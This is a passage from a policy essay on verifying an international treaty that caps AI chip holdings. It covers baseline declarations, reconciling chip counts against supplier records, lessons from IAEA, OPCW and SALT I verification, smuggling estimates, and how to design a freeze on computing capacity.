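| A company from Party A owns chips in a country outside the treaty | A | Nobody |

Only the main entry would count towards a party's total, so no chip would count twice. Comparing the two reports would expose mistakes. If C lists 200,000 American-owned chips and the United States lists 180,000 in C, the two governments would have to explain the difference of 20,000.

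Leases on whole servers can last for years, but a cloud customer can start and stop renting within minutes. A register updated every 90 days can't track such short rentals, and naming every small customer would be pointless. The sample entry names only customers above about 760 H100s, a threshold taken from the American remote-access rule. Scher and colleagues would let countries outside the agreement keep renting chips in member countries, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips, but they suggest that the coalition could ban this if necessary.

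Counting chips by location also leaves open who keeps the allowance when chips move. Suppose a company from Party A has 200,000 chips in Party C, where local companies hold another 100,000. A freeze by location would give C an allowance of 300,000. If the company later takes its chips home, C can replace them with its own, while the returning chips may put A over its cap. Party A would probably refuse to sign unless the treaty let the allowance move with the chips. C would object to that just as strongly, since it supplied the land and electricity.

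### Secrecy and staged disclosure

A government might reasonably hesitate to hand over a complete register, because it would show rivals where the country's computing capacity is, how its owners have connected it and who uses it. Rivals could also use the register as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities partly because that makes them easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement, and the draft permits military action as a last resort.

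Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are visible from their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. Declaring sites this large would mostly reveal details such as the network design and the customers. Declaring smaller military and intelligence clusters would be more sensitive.

The CFE states gave each other the coordinates and contents of their army bases, which shows that rivals can accept a great deal of openness. The treaty still allowed less detail for some equipment. Internal security forces could report only regional totals for their personnel carriers, and states gave only national totals for weapons they used in research. In the 1991 nuclear treaty START I, the United States and the Soviet Union put site coordinates and diagrams in a classified agreement. Under a chip treaty, governments could likewise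 publish national totals and share the locations with each other confidentially.

To protect secrecy, the MIRI draft would let inspectors at sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and have less physical access, but the party would still have to list the chips there. Relaxing the inspections rather than the declaration seems right, since inspectors can't monitor a cluster that is missing from the register. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could look unfair. A party that could decide which of its own sites were sensitive would also be tempted to name many of them.

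They also suggest disclosure in stages. Parties might declare all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then start with the largest sites while they hire more staff, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

A sealed declaration could reduce that risk. On the cutoff date, each party would write its full register and run every entry through a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. It would hand over only the fingerprints at first, then reveal the entries in stages. If it changed even one serial number in the meantime, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match. The party would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, or rivals could guess the entry for a well-known data centre and check their guess against the fingerprint.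 Sealing would prevent a party from changing its list during inspections, but not from leaving out a site at the start.

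## Checking that a declaration is complete

A declaration is correct if everything on it is accurate, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can sample serial numbers from the register, whereas they have no list of the chips a party left out. If Party B hides 20,000 chips in one of 10,000 warehouses, inspectors who search 250 warehouses at random have a 2.5% chance of searching that one.

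Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, mostly looked at what countries had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In a transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the IAEA's Demetrius Perricos recalls the lesson that it was not enough for declarations to be correct, and that the agency needed to work towards making sure they were complete.

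Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they estimate how much it should have and compare that with what it declared. They have done this in South Africa, North Korea and Syria, with very different results.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa agreed to inspections in September 1991 and sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities six weeks later. Inspectors had to establish whether the list accounted for everything that two uranium enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product rich in uranium-235, the kind that fuels bombs and most reactors, and a depleted remainder. The amounts should balance:

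uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the remainder + losses

If more went in than came out, someone may have hidden enriched uranium.

South Africa had kept many records from the mid-1970s, although the agreement required only five years' worth. The inspectors asked for more records than South Africa first offered, including the older plant's electricity use, and compared them all with the declared production. The balances still showed apparent discrepancies at both plants, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Poor bookkeeping could explain them. Managers at the older plant had measured the enriched uranium carefully but not the depleted uranium, because it was worth little. In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

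Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six and part of a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), and had destroyed most of the programme's secret documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors had visited the planned test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1992. They correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing but did not learn about two test shafts there.

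The list of material nevertheless seems to have been complete. South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and declared it with the rest, and a later audit matched the uranium the weapons programme had received with what it had returned. The inspectors had the correct quantity but did not learn from their accounting that some of the uranium had been used in weapons. That failure would matter less under a cap on chips, which limits quantity.

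By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. Its team had examined thousands of records and reduced the discrepancy at the plant that made the weapons uranium to within normal uncertainty. The other plant's discrepancy was still unresolved almost two years after the work began, even though the government had let inspectors into every place they asked to see.

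Retired chips could cause the same trouble as depleted uranium, because owners have little reason to keep good records of things they consider worthless. Party A retires 2 million chips a year. If it has no paperwork for 5% of them, inspectors cannot account for 100,000 chips each year.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea made its first declaration to the IAEA in May 1992. It included about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single batch in 1990.

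Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, another radioactive metal. Separating the plutonium removes any americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample gives a rough date for the separation. These samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several batches between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

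Within a year, physical evidence had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much was missing. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites it believed held waste from the undeclared batches. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the decision. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. American intelligence thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors still have not been able to determine the amount, more than thirty years later.

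Chips leave fewer traces than plutonium. An operator who moved 100,000 chips out of a building might leave little evidence except electricity bills and oversized cooling equipment.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, confirmed that Syria's declared chemicals had left the country in 2014 and that other countries had destroyed them. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took this as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

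Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights.

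After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to help the OPCW. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several of these, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syria's UN representative told the Security Council that by June the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

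The work is still slow. Between March 2025 and May 2026 inspectors visited just over 20 locations, including some declared sites, and fighting in the region forced them to leave for several weeks. According to the OPCW, only 11 of the 23 people they had asked to interview were available by January. More than twelve years after Syria joined the convention, the OPCW still does not consider the country's declaration complete.

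The OPCW had suspected for most of that time that Syria was hiding something. It found the bombs only after a new government gave it access to the sites, documents and former staff. A chip treaty can't count on a change of government, so its inspectors would need evidence from outside the country they are checking. They have a better chance of getting it than chemical weapons inspectors did, because a few companies supply most of the world's AI chips.

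### Reconciling the count

Inspectors can calculate how many chips a party ought to have:

expected stock = recorded production + imports − exports − certified destruction

They then compare this with the declared stock. The records have to go back only to the oldest chips still in use, a shorter period than the fifteen years the South African records covered. At recent growth rates, about 97% of all the computing capacity ever sold was sold in the last four years.

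Suppose a party's records show that it has made 3 million chips, imported 2.6 million, exported 400,000 and destroyed 200,000. In millions, its expected stock is

3.0 + 2.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 5.0

Suppose records indicate that a party should have 5 million chips, but it declares 4.9 million. A 2% error in the records could easily account for the gap of 100,000, so inspectors can't tell whether the party has hidden the chips or lost the paperwork.

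If the error has a standard deviation of 2%, an honest party would show a shortfall of 100,000 chips or more about one time in six. If inspectors ignored any gap below 200,000, they would wrongly accuse an honest party only about 2% of the time, but they would also catch a party that hid 100,000 chips only about one time in six. To have a 95% chance of catching that party, with a 5% chance of a false accusation, they would need records accurate to about 0.6%.

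A gap of 100,000 chips is serious because that many H100s, running together at 40% of their 16-bit speed, would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours.

Chips are easier to count than uranium, because some uranium always sticks to the pipes during processing. Chips come in whole numbers and most carry serial numbers, so a 2% error would come from bad paperwork, which inspectors can trace. If manufacturers handed over the serial numbers of every chip they had sold, inspectors could match them against the register. They could then identify each of the 100,000 chips in the gap and question its first buyer.

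### Which records to trust

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, the factory that makes the processors | The most processors a customer could have received | The customer may be a front for somebody else |
| Memory suppliers | The most AI chips a party could have finished | Buyers may have stockpiled memory |
| Packaging plants | How many chips were ready to install | A state with its own plants controls the records |
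| Sales | The first buyer | The buyer may have resold the chips |
| Serial numbers | Whether a chip appears on two registers or none | Manufacturers would have to share their lists |
| Power use | Whether a building uses more electricity than its declared chips need | Chips in storage use none |

For most Western chips, these records belong to separate companies in several countries. A party that wanted to hide 100,000 imported Nvidia chips would have to get false figures from Nvidia, the foundry, the memory supplier and the packaging plant. Reconciliation should therefore work well for countries that import their chips, at least for tracing chips to the first buyer.

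Comparing records would work much less well for a country that makes its own chips, such as China, because the government could alter all the records together. Inspectors could still use imports of components to estimate the most chips the country could have made. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained enough foreign high-bandwidth memory for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. If China declared 500,000 of them, inspectors could ask what happened to the memory for the other 1.1 million. This check will weaken as China makes more of its own memory.

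Power use is the best evidence that does not depend on paperwork. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts. That load is hard to hide in one place but much easier to hide when spread across hundreds of ordinary data centres.

Tracking chips from the start would make future counts far more reliable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry, a documented chain of custody for each chip, identity checks on buyers, and checks on where chips end up after a sale. For chips already sold, someone would have to fill in the missing years from the records described above.

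### How smuggled chips distort the count

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. The figure in H100-equivalents could be considerably higher, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

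Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of the gap need not be smuggling, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. Many are also ordinary servers that anyone may export. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

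Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The total is probably higher, since they believe the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is harder to assess because it is partly based on private sources.

Smuggling can make an honest country look guilty. Suppose smugglers move 200,000 chips from Party C to Party B, and neither country records the move:

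| Party | Expected from records | Actually held | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 million | 2 million | 200,000 too many |
| C | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 missing |
| Both | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | No difference |

If B declares honestly, inspectors may suspect it of inventing chips to raise its allowance. If B hides the smuggled chips, its declaration matches the records and inspectors blame C. Checking each country separately would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases. Inspectors should also add up the figures for the whole world, because smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the total. If B hides the chips, the worldwide count will be 200,000 short, and inspectors will know to keep looking.

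Under a freeze, B has a good reason to declare smuggled chips, since they raise its allowance, but it might hesitate if the declaration would expose its suppliers. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for its imported uranium to protect the sellers' identities, so the IAEA relied on accounting records and laboratory analysis of the uranium. Chip inspectors could similarly accept a chip with a valid serial number without asking who sold it. The United States would probably object, because this would turn violations of its export controls into a permanent Chinese allowance.

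### Proposals for finding undeclared chips

Researchers have written more about checking what known chips are doing than about finding unknown ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover both in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want states to confirm that declared uses are compliant, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

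Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that intercept network traffic or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one could verify compliance on its own, but that determined states could get around the technical ones unless there is substantial further research.

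For a baseline declaration, the three methods that depend on people look more useful at first, because inspectors can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found. In Syria, documents and interviews with former staff helped inspectors identify sites that the country should have declared, but much of that help came only after the government fell. Under a government willing to punish informers, a small and loyal team might keep undeclared chips secret for years.

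In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training a model across many sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors would first locate chips through self-reports and visits, or by monitoring the factories, and then install cameras to check that the chips stay put.

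Inspectors could start using the cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that report their own location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could make it report a false one. Existing chips might also need an extra processor to report their location. The cameras and location reports would be useful after the baseline count, but neither would reveal a chip that inspectors had missed.

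In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) propose that governments turn their goals into specific claims that the other side can check through oversight, technical proofs or features of the infrastructure. They also propose that the two countries develop verification tools both can trust. For chips, a suitable claim might be "we held no more than 2 million H100-equivalents on the cutoff date". Proving it requires evidence about every place where more chips might be.

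These proposals fit together fairly well. Suppliers' records and physical counts should come first, because they need no new technology and cover most of the world's chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could then help explain the gaps.

### Telling error from concealment

Honest mistakes should go in both directions. If inspectors find 20 errors in a declaration, and each was equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least 17 would favour the party that made it is about 0.13%. But companies probably forget idle chips more often than they count chips twice, so an honest declaration might tend to undercount.

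What happens when inspectors ask questions also matters. In South Africa, the main discrepancy shrank as inspectors received more records. In North Korea, new evidence cast more doubt on the declaration, and the government closed off the places where inspectors could have settled the matter. Some of Syria's omissions may have been accidental, according to Al-Bab, but suspicion of deliberate concealment grew over time.

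Syria's behaviour in 2021 gave plenty of grounds for suspicion. The OPCW had told it not to move certain sealed gas cylinders without written consent. Syria then said that an air strike had destroyed them 60 kilometres from where they were supposed to be, according to Al-Bab (2021). It also took until August to answer a proposal for talks in May, and then refused a visa.

None of these signs is conclusive. South Africa gave inspectors excellent access while it was still hiding the history of its weapons programme. In 2026, under Syria's much more helpful new government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported the site to the OPCW. The government opened an investigation and kept the inspectors informed, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible, but the cylinders were still missing in May.

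Inspectors could ask for the serial numbers of the chips missing from a declaration. Chips that a company forgot to declare should be scattered across many buyers, dates and models. If most of the missing chips are recent, powerful and bought through the same few dealers, concealment is much more likely.

### Amnesty for late corrections

A party that has hidden chips, or discovered a mistake, may be afraid to correct its declaration. An amnesty would remove the penalty, but that alone may not be enough. Suppose an owner can earn $25,000 from a hidden chip, but will lose the chip and pay a $50,000 fine if inspectors find it. If *p* is the chance of discovery, hiding the chip is worth

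(1 − *p*) × 25,000 − *p* × 50,000 = 25,000 − 75,000*p*

If the amnesty cancels the fine but the owner must surrender the chip, the owner gains by coming forward only when the chance of discovery is above one in three. If the owner may sell the chip for $15,000, that threshold falls to about 13%. A generous amnesty can therefore work even when inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden chip.

This reasoning applies better to companies than to governments with something serious to hide. Syria ignored a 90-day deadline in 2020, probably because one of the demands was to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in 2017, which would have meant admitting responsibility. South Africa had already given up its weapons when it disclosed them, so it had much less to lose.

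A freeze creates the opposite problem, because parties could use an amnesty to "discover" forgotten chips and raise their allowances. The treaty could prevent this by giving less to those who come forward later:

| When the party reports the missing chips | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Within 90 days of the declaration | No penalty. The chips earn an allowance if suppliers' records show that the party had them on the cutoff date |
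| Later, but before inspectors ask about them | No penalty and no allowance. The owner may sell them to a party with room under its cap |
| After inspectors ask about them | A violation, unless the party can show that it made an honest mistake |

The 90 days match the time the CFE states had to correct their data. Inspectors would have to record the date and subject of every question, or a party could claim it had been about to report the chips anyway.

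## Freezing holdings at their current level

Once inspectors accept a baseline declaration, the treaty must set how many chips each party may keep. The simplest rule is to freeze each party's holdings at their level on the cutoff date. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972 without ever agreeing how many land-based launchers the Soviet Union had. In 2020 the United States and Russia tried to freeze their numbers of nuclear warheads and failed, partly because they could not agree how to establish the starting number.

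### The missile freeze of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It was meant to last five years while their governments negotiated a fuller treaty. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls it a "holding action".

The agreement limited launchers, meaning the silos, pads and submarine tubes that fire missiles. Each country could count the other's silos by satellite, but not missiles stored in warehouses. Article I banned both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction.

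The text, reproduced in Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), gives no totals for these launchers. In a letter to Nixon that June, the State Department (1972) put the American total at 1,054 but could only estimate the Soviet one, at about 1,618 including unfinished launchers. The freeze could work without an agreed count because it banned starting new launchers, and satellites could spot a new silo even if nobody knew exactly how many old ones there were. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

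Either side could have rushed to start more silos in the five weeks between the signing and 1 July. To prevent this, the two delegations had already reached a separate understanding that both countries would observe the limits from the day of signature.

Submarine launchers did get agreed numbers, in a protocol to the agreement:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
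| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Land-based launchers, November 1978 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers, November 1978 | 656 | 950 |

To exceed its baseline, a country had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers, either submarine launchers or land-based types from before 1964. The United States could therefore add 54 submarine launchers by dismantling 54 old land-based ones, which would keep its total at 1,710. The Soviet total was about 2,358, or 38% more.

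By 1978 the Soviet Union had reached its maximum of 950 submarine launchers and had cut its land-based launchers by about 220. The United States had not swapped any land-based launchers for submarine launchers.

The Soviet Union did not always dismantle its old launchers on time. It was due to have dismantled 67 by early October 1976, but American intelligence could confirm only 39, with another 20 nearly complete, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*. A witness told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979 that Soviet officials had admitted they were behind.

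The Soviets also complained about 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan missiles. The United States had retired these without following the strict dismantling procedures the two countries later agreed on. It had sold some of the silos, and one in Idaho held pesticides. An American official told the hearing that he thought the Soviets raised the matter mainly to even the score. The next agreement, SALT II, ended the argument by excluding all 177. A chip treaty could likewise list chips that owners had scrapped or sold before the baseline, so that nobody could reopen the question.

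### More warheads in the same launchers

The freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads they could fire. The United States had added no launchers since 1967, but it was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. White House briefing notes, reproduced in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), expected a new missile, Minuteman III, to increase the warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100. By 1978 the United States had 550 land-based missiles of this kind with three warheads each, and 504 missiles with one:

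550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154

So the same 1,054 launchers now held about twice as many warheads, and the agreement allowed it.

The Soviet Union also put multiple-warhead missiles on more of its launchers between November 1978 and June 1979, while its launcher totals did not change, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The number of land-based launchers with these missiles rose from 576 to 608, and the number on submarines rose from 128 to 144.

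Missiles could also get bigger. The agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which covered any missile much larger than the biggest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet Union later replaced many SS-11s with the much larger SS-19. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled compliance questions for the United States, told the Senate hearing that the American announcement "clearly had no effect" on the replacement.

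A limit on silo size was also looser than it looked. The parties agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10–15%, but making a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper would increase its volume by 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

The freeze probably still did some good. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and at that rate would have added 1,000 more over the five years. But the White House acknowledged in its notes that the Soviet Union might not have planned to go any higher, so nobody can be sure how many launchers the agreement prevented.

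### Senator Jackson's objection

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, objected that the agreement let the Soviet Union have more launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration replied that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson answered, according to press comment reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He meant that the United States could lose its technical lead while the treaty kept the launcher numbers unequal.

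He turned out to be largely right about the technology. In 1972 the Soviet Union had no missiles in service that could send warheads to separate targets. By June 1979 it had 752 launchers for such missiles, compared with 1,046 in the United States.

Congress approved the freeze in September 1972 but added an amendment by Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. Up to 1,320 of each side's launchers could hold missiles with multiple warheads.

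SALT II set equal totals for both sides, which required better figures than the freeze had. When Brezhnev and President Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, the two countries also signed an agreed data base listing each side's holdings in ten categories as of 1 November 1978. Each government separately declared its holdings as of the day of signature. Both promised to update the agreed figures when the treaty took effect, but it never did.

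The 1972 ban on new silos worked about as well whether the Soviet Union had 1,600 or 1,700. An error of 100 would have mattered a great deal under the later limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers, because the Soviet Union declared 2,504 and the limit meant giving up 104. A chip treaty could follow the same sequence. Parties could stop adding capacity while inspectors checked the declarations, then negotiate limits that required some of them to give up chips.

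### The nuclear freeze campaign

In the early 1980s a much broader freeze became a mass political cause in the United States. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, started drafting her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in December 1979. In it, she called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reports that Forsberg said the idea had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

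The call for a nuclear freeze attracted little attention when it came out in April 1980. That November, voters in western Massachusetts backed a freeze, and in 1982 freeze measures were on 28 state and local ballots and passed on 25. In a national poll in April 1982, 74% of Americans supported a freeze that both sides could verify, and 18% opposed it. These figures come from the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, which also traces the fight in Congress.

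The US House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. Members had amended the second resolution so heavily that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The Senate shelved its own version that October by 58 votes to 40.

Supporters and opponents disagreed most about whether the existing balance was fair. Supporters said the two countries were roughly equal, because the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles while the United States had more warheads and bombers. President Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. In 1964, the United States had proposed a partial freeze, which the Soviet Union refused because it was behind. By October 1983, the Soviet Union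 was proposing a full freeze at the United Nations.

Critics also argued that a freeze would not stay fair. It would stop the United States from improving its bombers and submarines, but the original proposal let the Soviet Union improve its air defences and its methods of hunting submarines. The American force could therefore become weaker even if it stayed the same size. A freeze on chips could have a similar effect, because the party whose researchers found better algorithms would get more from the same hardware.

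The two camps also disagreed about verification. Supporters thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a quota, because any new missile leaving a factory would be a violation. Critics replied that small weapons would be hard to track and that some aircraft could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. They expected negotiations over such details to take years.

Forsberg's version allowed owners to repair old weapons or replace them with the same type, but not with better ones. Supporters pointed to the last B-52 bombers, which the US Air Force had received in the early 1960s and expected to fly through the 1990s. Some still fly today. New submarines could replace old ones if they carried existing types of missile. Some production would still have to continue, because many warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen, half of which decays every 12 years. Governments would need reactors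 to make more.

Supporters thought both countries could maintain their forces this way for 20 or 30 years. The two governments never agreed to the freeze, so the idea was never tested.

### The warhead freeze talks of 2020

In October 2020 the United States and Russia seemed close to a one-year freeze on the total number of nuclear warheads each country held. Their only remaining nuclear arms treaty, New START, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not limit warheads in storage or on short-range weapons. The Trump administration wanted to pair a one-year extension of the treaty with a freeze on all warheads.

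On 20 October Russia offered to do both, provided that the United States made no additional demands. *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that American officials welcomed the offer but wanted each country to declare its total number of warheads. They also wanted monitors outside the plants where warheads are made. The monitoring did not have to start immediately, but Russia would have to agree to technical talks about it.

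Russia refused. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the Americans seemed to want "verification for the verification's sake". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would not go back to the system of the 1990s, when American inspectors sat outside Russian military plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*. By December the two sides still had not agreed on how to define a warhead, declare stockpiles, exchange data or carry out verification.

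The United States wanted to write verification into the deal before it extended New START, while Russia wanted to discuss verification afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, told Schifrin in *U.S., Russia close to a deal on nuclear arms control* that verification was "an intrinsic part" of arms control.

The missing number was one of several obstacles to a freeze. Russia made its offer two weeks before the American election, and Joe Biden had already promised to extend New START without conditions. Reif and Bugos report doubts about whether either government really wanted a deal. After Biden took office, the two countries extended the treaty for five years without a warhead freeze.

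The American demand was still reasonable, because without declared totals neither country could have shown later that the other had exceeded its total. The 1972 freeze did not need declared totals because satellites could see new silos, but a new warhead looks much like an old one and fits inside an ordinary building.

### What a chip freeze should count

Chips, like warheads, are hard to count, but satellites could detect the construction of large data centres, as they can with missile silos. States could therefore agree quickly to stop building new data centres above a certain size, and the freeze could begin without a baseline count of chips.

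A construction freeze would not limit computing capacity for long, because owners could upgrade the chips in existing buildings. A building with 100 megawatts of power can run about 71,000 H100s. If a newer chip did twice as much work for the same electricity, the building would soon have the computing capacity of about 142,000 H100s. Owners could also fill any buildings that were still empty when the freeze began. The freeze could be a useful stopgap while inspectors count chips, but it couldn't replace the count.

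Freezing the number of chips would leave a similar loophole. Suppose all of Party A's 10 million chips are H100s and it retires 2 million in the first year. It replaces them with chips that, like Google's TPUv7, each do 2.3 times the work of an H100. In millions of H100-equivalents, A would then have

8 + 2 × 2.3 = 12.6

Its capacity would grow by 26% in a year even though its number of chips stayed the same. The result depends on what the treaty freezes and what it lets A buy:

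| Rule | New chips A may install in the first year | A's capacity at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the number of chips | 2 million of the newer chips | 12.6 million |
| Freeze the number, and allow only the same model | 2 million H100s | 10 million |
| Freeze computing capacity | About 870,000 of the newer chips | 10 million |
| Ban all new chips | None | 8 million |

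A freeze on the number of chips could also change the balance between parties. If export controls prevented Party B from buying the newer chips, B could only replace its H100s with more H100s. Party A's capacity would rise from five times B's to 6.3 times within a year, though neither party would have more chips than before. The United States similarly added warheads to its missiles after 1972 without adding missiles.

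Freezing capacity in H100-equivalents is therefore better, though upgrades could still improve chips considerably in ways this unit doesn't measure, such as faster memory. The parties could add a second limit on total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read data from memory. SALT II similarly set a separate limit for launchers with multiple warheads. However, negotiators would have another number to dispute with every extra limit.

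The treaty would also need an agreed definition of an AI chip that covered future designs. During SALT I the Soviet Union argued that the freeze should not apply to mobile land-based missiles because neither country had any. A government could say the same about a new kind of processor that did not exist on the cutoff date. A definition based on what a processor can do would prevent that argument, as long as every party accepted it. The Soviet Union never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile in SALT I, and it later deployed the SS-19, which was heavy by that definition.

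### Replacing old chips under a freeze

A replacement right lets a party replace a retired chip without using up new allowance. Without one, a freeze turns into a gradual phase-out.

Forsberg's rule of replacing like with like would be awkward for chips. Manufacturers stop making old models, so someone would have to keep producing H100s to supply replacements. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, and owners would resent having to buy worse ones. It makes more sense to let a party replace old chips with new ones of equal total capacity, for instance by retiring 2.3 million H100s and installing 1 million chips like the TPUv7.

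The treaty should specify when owners must retire the chips they replace. SALT I let a country wait until a new submarine began sea trials before it started dismantling the old launchers, and the Soviet Union then fell behind on the dismantling. Suppose A replaces 2 million chips evenly over a year, but each old chip keeps running for three months after its replacement starts work. A would then be 500,000 chips over its limit at any given time, which is a quarter of B's total. Replacing chips takes far less time than building a submarine, so the treaty could reasonably require owners to switch off old chips before starting new ones. Inspectors could then certify that the owner had destroyed the old chips or sold them to a party with room under its cap.

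Unused replacement rights should expire too. If A could save them for three years, it could run down its stock by 6 million chips and then install 6 million H100-equivalents of the newest hardware at once. That sudden jump might alarm rivals even though A had stayed within its total. Expiry after about a year would give owners time to order replacements without letting them build up a large reserve of rights.

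### Why a freeze is easy to propose and hard to accept

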